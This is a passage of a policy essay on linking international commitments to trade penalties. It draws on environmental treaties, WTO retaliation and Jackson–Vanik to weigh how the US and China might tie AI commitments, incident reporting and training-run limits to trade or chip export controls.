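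A government can also link its promises to other governments with its promises to its own citizens. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) models a government for which a breach at home can trigger a breakdown of cooperation abroad, and vice versa. If its promises are more credible at one level, the extra credibility can support cooperation at the other. Lohmann also finds that under some conditions the government does better to keep the two separate. Downs and Jones cite this work but expect only a handful of agreements to meet the conditions for successful linkage, partly because costs fluctuate. They add that usually only a very large state or a coordinated group can use linkage to change another state's conduct dramatically, and that this becomes harder as the target becomes more powerful.

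### Ozone, tuna and endangered species

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known environmental treaty with trade restrictions. It bans members from importing these chemicals from non-members. The ban removed a competitive advantage of staying out and discouraged manufacturers from moving production to non-member countries. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a draft of a study discussed below, reports that 151 countries joined after the protocol took effect in 1989, and that members amended it 19 times between 1990 and 2018.

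It is unclear how much of this the trade restrictions explain. The draft cites research concluding that they gave several countries enough reason to join, and a statistical study by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg that disputes this. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so money may have mattered as much as the threat to trade. Some manufacturers that had opposed the protocol developed profitable substitutes and then lobbied for stricter limits.

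By Downs and Jones's test, the import ban looks largely defensive. It covered the chemicals that the treaty controls and prevented outside producers from undermining the members' efforts. It also applied to countries that had made no promise about the ozone layer and so could not have broken one. Its success is therefore weak evidence that governments could enforce an arms treaty by restricting trade in unrelated goods.

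Members of the Atlantic tuna convention similarly refused imports of tuna caught by ships registered in certain non-member countries. Shipowners who lost access to these markets pressed their governments to act. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing practices and joined. These small countries had much to lose from exclusion and little ability to retaliate, which fits Downs and Jones's point about power.

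The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species allows a broader penalty. Its standing committee can recommend that members stop trading in all the species it covers with a country that persistently breaks the rules, even if the violations concerned only one. In March 2023 the convention's secretariat announced such a suspension against Mexico, which had not produced an adequate plan to stop illegal fishing for totoaba. The nets used to catch this fish also kill the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. Mexican exporters of crocodile leather and ornamental plants faced losses because of a fishery they had no part in. The suspension ended the next month, after Mexico submitted an acceptable plan. The penalty produced a plan quickly, but submitting a plan is much easier than ending illegal fishing.

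A target can also leave the treaty. The convention recommended suspending wildlife trade with the United Arab Emirates in 1985, and the country withdrew in 1988. Until it rejoined in 1990, it had no obligations under the treaty that the penalty was meant to enforce.

### Retaliation across agreements at the WTO

The WTO has formal rules for retaliating under one agreement against a breach of another. A country that wins a dispute should first retaliate in the same sector. If this is impractical or ineffective, it may retaliate in another sector under the same agreement, and only then under a different agreement. Small countries have particular reason to want the last option because they may import too little to hurt a large partner with tariffs, and tariffs on goods they need would hurt their own economies.

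In 2000, WTO arbitrators allowed Ecuador to suspend obligations worth up to $201.6 million a year, including the protection of European intellectual property, in the same dispute over bananas that had led the United States to impose tariffs on European goods. Ecuador never did so. The arbitrators gave Antigua and Barbuda similar permission in 2007, worth $21 million a year, because of American restrictions on online gambling. A decade later, Antigua and Barbuda had still not used this permission, and the United States had not settled the dispute.

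Brazil had more success than Antigua in its dispute over American cotton subsidies. In 2009 the arbitrators allowed it to retaliate against US services and intellectual property if the amount owed exceeded a certain level. Brazil began preparing to do so. In response to the threat, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, without yet removing most of the subsidies. Brazil's market was large enough for American companies to care about, whereas Antigua had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants.

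These penalties are much milder than those in the formal models. The WTO limits retaliation to the harm the injured country suffered, so the European Union could break its promises on bananas without losing all its other trade agreements. This weakens the deterrent but also prevents a single dispute from destroying the whole system.

### Trade clauses in 647 environmental agreements

Successful treaties such as the Montreal Protocol may be unusual. In *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) ask whether trade clauses are associated with the growth of environmental treaties across 647 multilateral agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. The draft distinguishes 28 types of clause that restrict trade, such as import bans, from 20 that liberalise it. It counts how many countries joined each agreement after it took effect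 and how often members amended it.

The main comparison allows for the age and length of each agreement. The percentages in this table follow from the draft's coefficients.

| One additional clause | Difference in later amendments | Difference in later members |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting trade | 23% more | 15% more |
| Liberalising trade | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Morin and colleagues suggest that restrictive clauses attract members because companies outside the treaty fear losing markets. They also suggest that these clauses lead to amendments by strengthening companies that profit from stricter rules. The link with amendments appears only in agreements that have a formal amendment procedure. The link with membership becomes much weaker after controlling for the number of original members. The coefficient on the draft's index of restrictiveness falls from 2.53 to 1.04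 and is then only marginally significant.

The association may have other causes, because negotiators do not add these clauses at random. Governments may restrict trade mainly when they already consider a problem serious, and such treaties might grow anyway. The clauses also vary widely, and some, such as labelling rules and quarantine requirements, are not penalties. The appendix lists only 23 agreements that regulate imports from non-members and 32 that regulate exports to them. Because the study measures whether treaties grow, not whether members keep them, it supports using trade restrictions to attract members more than using them to punish breaches.

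### Wider disputes and threats nobody carries out

Linkage gives countries more to argue about. Limão reports that WTO disputes over non-trade issues roughly tripled between 1994 and 1999 compared with the previous four years, mostly because of intellectual property. Some increase was inevitable after the WTO's 1994 founding agreements introduced new rules on intellectual property. Limão thought it too early to say whether the disputes would harm cooperation on trade.

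Countries outside a linked deal can lose too. Conconi describes a later model by Limão in which a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The large country can demand more if its tariffs on other countries are high, so it has a reason to raise them.

Governments often avoid the trouble of enforcement by writing weak clauses. Conconi cites a comparison of 14 European and 14 American trade agreements, in which the European ones had almost four times as many provisions on matters outside the WTO's mandate, but many of these were not legally enforceable. Just over a third of the 279 trade agreements in a later survey had enforceable provisions of this kind. Bargaining over many issues is also slow and expensive, which Conconi thinks helps explain why linkage is more common in regional agreements than in global ones.

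Even an enforceable penalty may not be credible, because trade restrictions usually hurt the country that imposes them. In a presentation published by EAERE (2025), an association of environmental economists, Bård Harstad proposes a trade agreement that avoids this problem. The European Union would charge no tariffs as long as its partner protected the partner's forests, while the partner could keep some tariffs on European goods. If the partner's forest policy worsened, the tariff advantage would pass to the European Union. Europe would benefit from this penalty, so it would have no reason to negotiate it away. Harstad developed the idea for the trade deal between the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur. He estimates that without such terms, the deal could increase farmland by 5%. The European Union would still have to resist pressure from its own importers, and both sides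 would have to agree on how to measure forest policy.

Linkage is harder for a group of countries, because each may wait for the others to act. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, discuss calculations by the economist William Nordhaus on tariffs against countries that fail to cut emissions. Depending on the size of the tariff and the damage done by carbon, linkage may produce full cooperation on trade and climate, partial cooperation on both, or no benefit. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, consider whether countries would choose to link at all. If each decides alone, linkage is at best a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so countries may fail to link even when all would benefit. A binding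 agreement to link could solve this, but countries would have to negotiate it first.

### Resentment and what coerced compliance reveals

A powerful target may reject the whole bargain. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became US law in January 1975, made normal trade relations with the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration, mainly for the benefit of Soviet Jews. Within days, Moscow repudiated a 1972 trade agreement rather than accept what it called interference in its internal affairs. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. The amendment doesn't explain all of this, since the fall began in 1974, and emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979 with the law still in force. But the United States lost the trade agreement because of the amendment and didn't secure a lasting commitment on emigration.

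Other states also learn little about a government's reliability from coerced compliance. In Guzman's threshold model, observers learn from compliance only when they had expected a breach. If a state kept agreement B in the example above when it stood to gain 4 and lose only 2 by breaking it, its partners would be surprised and would trust it more. Once B is linked to A, they expect the state to comply to avoid losing 10, so its compliance gives them no reason to think it would keep B if the linkage ended. After years of successful linkage, the partners could therefore still depend on the penalty as much as they did at the start.

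## What follows for tying AI commitments to trade, chips and arms control?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about the dangers of AI while they were arguing over tariffs, computer chips and rare earths, which are metals used in missiles, drones and other high-tech products. They have promised each other very little about AI, so neither has much of a record of keeping such promises. Officials considering a stronger agreement will have to decide how far to judge the other side's AI promises by its conduct in those disputes, and whether to make AI promises depend on trade or on the supply of chips.

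### The US–China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then stopped. That November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

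These US-China discussions of AI began within trade talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss economic issues, and the two teams also talked about AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

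Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promised the next exchange by November. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that it gave no opening date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Trump also made clear that he intended to share little, saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

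On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Exporters now need licences to send these chips to most companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. Suppliers also need a licence if they know an overseas data centre will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* describes the terms.

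The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced few details about AI. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account said the two countries should keep the technology "always under human control", and that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without saying what these were. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

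A promise like this will do little for either side's reputation. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a major operation on its own, so in Guzman's threshold model observers would learn almost nothing from seeing the promise kept. They also have no way to see whether it is kept. Observers could learn more from the incident channel. A government that reports an accident in one of its laboratories embarrasses itself and may reveal what its models can do, so an early report would be a real sign of reliability.

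### The same officials for trade, chips and AI

In the US–China talks, the officials who handle trade also handle AI, whereas most issue areas have their own officials. Bessent leads for the United States on relations with China and set up the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. An official who feels cheated over chips may have to discuss AI accidents with the same counterpart days later.

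Even so, complaints about broken trade promises did not stop either side from agreeing to the AI measures. Bessent said in September that China had kept its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that US officials said rare earth deliveries were falling short too. In the same week, the United States extended its trade truce with China by two months and agreed to the incident channel.

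China made a similar complaint in November, when its foreign ministry said the new chip rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule deviated from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry identified the promise the United States had supposedly broken. Two days later Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety.

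These events are a weak test of spillover, because neither the channel nor the Shenzhen statement requires much trust. China also had practical reasons for restraint. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing even tighter controls. Xi could therefore have come to trust Washington less and still had good reason to be friendly.

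### Distrust of motives

Chinese commentators draw conclusions about AI from the chip dispute, but mostly about what the United States wants. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), Thorbecke connects this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. This is a kind of spillover, since conduct over chips affects expectations about AI. But someone could be certain that the United States would keep an AI agreement to the letter and still believe the agreement was designed to hold China back.

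A proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, met the same suspicion. In September he called for "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI and for tighter controls on chips so that democracies would keep a lead "as large as possible". Beijing read this as a plan to freeze the race while the Americans were ahead, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (The Brussels Times). Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (Trivium China Podcast) that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

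In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls telling someone in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. The remark expresses a fear of losing the wider contest, since no American breach of an arms treaty caused the Soviet collapse. A spotless American record on arms control would therefore not remove that fear.

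Accusations about cyberattacks and stolen technology are more closely connected to AI. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American suspicions that people in China could use advanced US models to attack infrastructure, and similar fears in China about US attacks. American officials have also taken up companies' complaints that Chinese developers steal from their models. A government that believes its rival already copies models in secret has reason to expect secrecy about training them too.

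Officials and analysts disagree about whether these subjects can be kept apart. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks as a US official, was less hopeful. He said in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that leaders on both sides have to see AI in the context of every other issue they face, including rare earths and the war in Iran.

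### Which records are informative?

Under Downs and Jones's two conditions, a past breach is evidence of how a state would treat an AI agreement if the pressure that caused the breach would also strain the AI agreement, and if the state valued the broken agreement at least as much as the AI one. Suppose the AI agreement limits the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. A government would be most tempted to break it if it feared that its rival was secretly ahead, if researchers found a way to make models much more powerful, or if its armed forces wanted a better model.

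Tariff disputes have little in common with a limit on AI training, because the pressure to protect farmers or steelworkers hardly affects such a limit. A recession could strain both trade commitments and the limit, since a government might not want to slow an industry that was keeping the economy growing. But a limit intended to prevent a catastrophe should be worth more to both sides than a promise to buy soybeans, so under the value condition a shortfall in soybean purchases is weak evidence of whether a government would keep to the limit.

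Chip controls are harder to classify because they usually break no promise. The United States never promised to sell China its best chips, and a smuggler who breaks American export law has not broken a Chinese commitment. But if Washington offers chips in exchange for AI limits, its record on the controls becomes highly informative about whether it would keep its side of the deal. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which a former US official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment called transformational. Eleven months later the administration closed other routes to American computing power, though H200 sales remained legal under licence. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expects Congress to add more controls through the annual defence bill. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as still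 undecided between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly. Officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt an offer to supply chips for ten years, even if they thought the United States reliable in everything else.

The 2015 cyber agreement between the United States and China is probably the closest precedent. That September, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up a regular ministerial dialogue and a hotline, much like the arrangements of 2026. Hidden training runs and cyber theft are both secret and potentially very profitable, and a government can blame either on a private company.

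The agreement seemed to work at first. In 2016 the security company FireEye, which had followed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, reported far fewer break-ins. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so FireEye also pointed to other causes, such as changes in the Chinese military and American legal action against hackers. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the limits of the agreement. Beijing has consistently denied supporting such theft.

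By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington had justified its tariffs partly by accusing China of stealing secrets online. The tariffs were therefore partly a trade penalty for conduct in cyberspace. They may also have removed one of China's reasons for restraint, since it had agreed in 2015 under the threat of American sanctions. This history can be read pessimistically, as evidence that China breaks secret promises, or optimistically, as evidence that such promises hold while the two countries get on well.

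Like AI, arms control involves military rivalry and secrecy, but the United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. Each would therefore have to judge the other by its treatment of third countries. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president, and another change could end an AI agreement in the same way.

| Record | Pressure it shares with a limit on AI training | Value to the state compared with the AI limit | What it says about AI |
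|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and farm purchases | Little, except in a recession | Probably lower | Little |
| Chip controls | Rivalry over AI itself | Not applicable unless a promise is involved | A lot about offers of chips, less about limits on training |
| 2015 cyber agreement | Commercial rivalry and the chance to cheat secretly | Probably lower | A fair amount, but the two sides dispute the record |
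| Arms control | Military rivalry, secrecy and changes of leader | Similar | A fair amount, but little of it concerns US–China agreements |

These are judgements, since nobody has measured how much either government values such agreements. They also apply to a strict limit on training, not to every AI promise. For the incident channel, the most useful record may come from public health. Schaefer suggests that China would share little after a major AI security incident, as it did with COVID-19. Health and AI are distant fields, but officials in both have the same reason to stay silent, because an early report exposes their own failure. By that reasoning, a partner can learn more about whether the channel would work from a delay in reporting a virus than from a broken tariff promise.

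Governments may rely more on such comparisons now, while AI is a new field, than they will later. This is an inference from Downs and Jones's argument about new states, and no study has tested it for AI. If it is right, a dispute over chips or hacking should damage trust most in the next few years, and less as each side sees how the other uses the channel.

### Four proposals for linkage

Several researchers have proposed enforcing AI commitments through trade or the supply of chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI meets a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation would check each country's laws and how well regulators applied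 them, while governments would oversee their own companies.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club led by the United States and its allies, which dominate the production of advanced chips. Members would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of the technology, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. The suppliers' sales records would help show who had enough chips for a very large model.

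The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published a much stricter draft agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training. Inspectors would track chips and monitor data centres, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones. Members could respond to a dangerous violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force.

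Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual slowdown. This threat would apply before China had promised anything, so it resembles Jackson–Vanik more than a penalty for a breach.

| Proposal | What triggers the penalty | Who imposes it | Who can detect the trigger |
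|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Failure to get or keep a certificate | Each member, through import bans and perhaps chip controls | The certifying organisation |
| O'Keefe | Staying outside the club or undercutting its rules | The countries that make chips | National regulators and chip suppliers |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Training above the cap, or a hidden data centre | The members of the coalition | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |
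| Goldstein and Salib | Refusal to accept a mutual slowdown | The United States | Anyone, because the refusal is public |

Amodei's plan also combines pacing with chip controls, but the two are not linked in the same sense. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. The published accounts do not mention ending the chip controls if China complied. Controls that stayed in place whatever China did might slow its progress but would give it no reason to keep a promise.

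### A suspected training run during a tariff dispute

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. A's satellites and estimates of electricity use then suggest that a data centre in B is training a large model that B has not declared. B has also just broken a promise to cut tariffs.

Before seeing this evidence, A thought there was a 10% chance that B was hiding a run. Evidence like this would appear in 80% of cases with a hidden run, but also in 20% of cases without one, because data centres use a lot of power for ordinary work. Out of 100 cases, 10 would involve a hidden run, and the evidence would appear in 8 of those and in 18 of the other 90. A should put the chance of a hidden run at 8 in 26, or 31%. If the tariff violation had raised A's starting estimate to 12%, the same evidence would bring it to 35%.

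A now asks to send inspectors. In normal times, a state with something to hide would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. During a tariff dispute, an innocent state might refuse half the time because it suspects A wants to gain leverage in the trade talks or study its technology. Suppose inspectors would find 90% of hidden runs and never report one that did not exist.

| What A has learned | Chance of a hidden run, no tariff dispute | Chance of a hidden run, tariff dispute |
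|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 12% |
| Satellites and power use suggest a run | 31% | 35% |
| B then refuses an inspection | 80% | 50% |
| B instead admits inspectors, who find nothing | 0.5% | 1% |

The broken tariff promise itself adds only a few percentage points to A's suspicion. The dispute does more harm by making a refusal to admit inspectors ambiguous. A could otherwise be fairly confident that a state that refused was cheating, but the dispute leaves it with no better than even odds of being right, so it may either punish an innocent state or ignore a guilty one.

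The next question is whether B would hide a run at all. Suppose a hidden run is worth 6 to B, and A has a 50% chance of proving it took place. The AI agreement is worth 10 to B, its trade agreement with A 20, and access to A's chips 4. Under a separate agreement, proof of a hidden run ends only the AI agreement. Under a fully linked one, a breach of either the AI or the trade agreement ends both. Under limited linkage, proof of a hidden run ends the AI agreement and A's chip sales to B, while a tariff dispute affects neither.

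| | Separate | Fully linked | Limited linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's loss if A proves a hidden run | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Expected loss at a 50% chance of proof | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Does B hide a run worth 6? | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of proof above which B complies | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Effect of the broken tariff promise on the AI agreement | None | Ends it | None |

Full linkage deters B best in theory, but B has already broken its tariff promise here, so full linkage would end the AI agreement before anyone asks about the data centre. A could overlook the tariffs to save the AI agreement, but B would then have less reason to believe A's threats. If the trade agreement had a 20% chance of collapsing each year for reasons unrelated to AI, a fully linked AI agreement would have a 67% chance of ending within five years. The US–China trade truce is at least that fragile. Leaders extended it by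 only two months in September, and it was due to expire in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Better detection can deter cheating as a larger penalty would. If inspectors have more than a 60% chance of proving a violation, a separate agreement deters B without putting trade or chips at risk, so A and B have little need for linkage.

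Limited linkage works in this example only while the chips are worth more than 2 to B. That condition could soon fail for China. Bessent acknowledged that it has bought few H200s while it develops its own chips. The penalty also disappears if A's legislature cuts off the chips for other reasons, because B would have no chip access left to lose. A would then have lost its threat without getting anything in return.

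The four proposals would handle the case differently. Trager and colleagues' organisation might find B's laws satisfactory and miss a training run that B's government was hiding. O'Keefe's club could stop new chip sales, but B might already have enough chips to finish the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's inspectors are the most likely to establish the facts, but if they could not get in, the coalition would have to consider very severe penalties on evidence no better than a coin toss. Goldstein and Salib's threat is meant to bring about an agreement, so it would have to remain available afterwards to deter a breach.

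A narrower trigger would help. If A and B agreed in advance that chip sales would stop whenever either refused an inspection, and resume when it relented, nobody would have to prove a hidden run existed. Innocent states would also have more reason to admit inspectors, even during a tariff dispute, so a refusal would again be a strong sign of cheating. Inspection rules would have to protect B's commercial and military secrets, or B would refuse for the reason the Soviet Union gave in the early 1960s.

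### Keeping AI apart from trade quarrels

China has repeatedly suspended talks on one subject to protest about another. In August 2022 it broke off climate talks and several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing did this to punish Washington, not because it had come to doubt American promises about the climate or nuclear weapons. If the two governments tied an AI channel to trade, it would be easy for Beijing to suspend that channel in the same way.

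An incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, because each side is then quickest to blame the other for an accident. Making the channel depend on good trade relations would defeat its purpose. Thorbecke argues that each side should let the other see what it fears and how it is responding, and that neither should exchange tariff truces or chip access for promises about shared risks.

Linkage could also confirm the suspicion that AI safety is a cover for containment. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September that measures in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries, and other members may object to a club that controls the supply of chips for the same reason. Unlike the small countries that gave way over Atlantic tuna, China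 can retaliate by restricting rare earths and many of the components that American data centres need.

The September summit dealt with AI and trade together but did not make one depend on the other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China listed the incident channel among eight points of consensus, alongside a tariff-cutting arrangement covering $30 billion of goods. Neither government said that the channel would close if the tariffs returned. Negotiating several subjects together can help each leader show some gains at home, and it carries much less risk than a rule that a failure in one ends the rest.

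### The case for linking AI to chips

Members of a standalone AI agreement may have too little to lose by breaking it. At present, a government that ignored the channel would lose only the channel. Until inspections can catch most cheating, a strict limit may be credible only if breaking it brings a penalty outside the agreement. China may also want something in return for accepting a strict limit. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

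Chip controls are better suited to this than tariffs because developers need chips to train models. Refusing to sell chips to a violator punishes the last hidden training run and makes the next one harder. The Montreal Protocol's import ban similarly covered the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A tariff on cars would hurt the violator without making anyone safer. Chip controls can also help with detection, since licences for overseas data centres give the United States some record of where Chinese companies rent computing power. Controls that are too strict make detection harder, because companies that switch to Chinese or smuggled chips leave no American records.

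For the United States and China, this favours limited linkage over either extreme, provided that the chips still matter to China and Washington can promise to keep supplying them. Neither condition is secure. American policy on chips changed twice in the year to November 2026, and a president cannot easily bind Congress or a successor. The two governments could more easily begin with the incident channel, which can be useful without penalties. They would need to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one. They would then start to build a record in AI itself, and would rely less on each other's record in areas such as the soybean trade.
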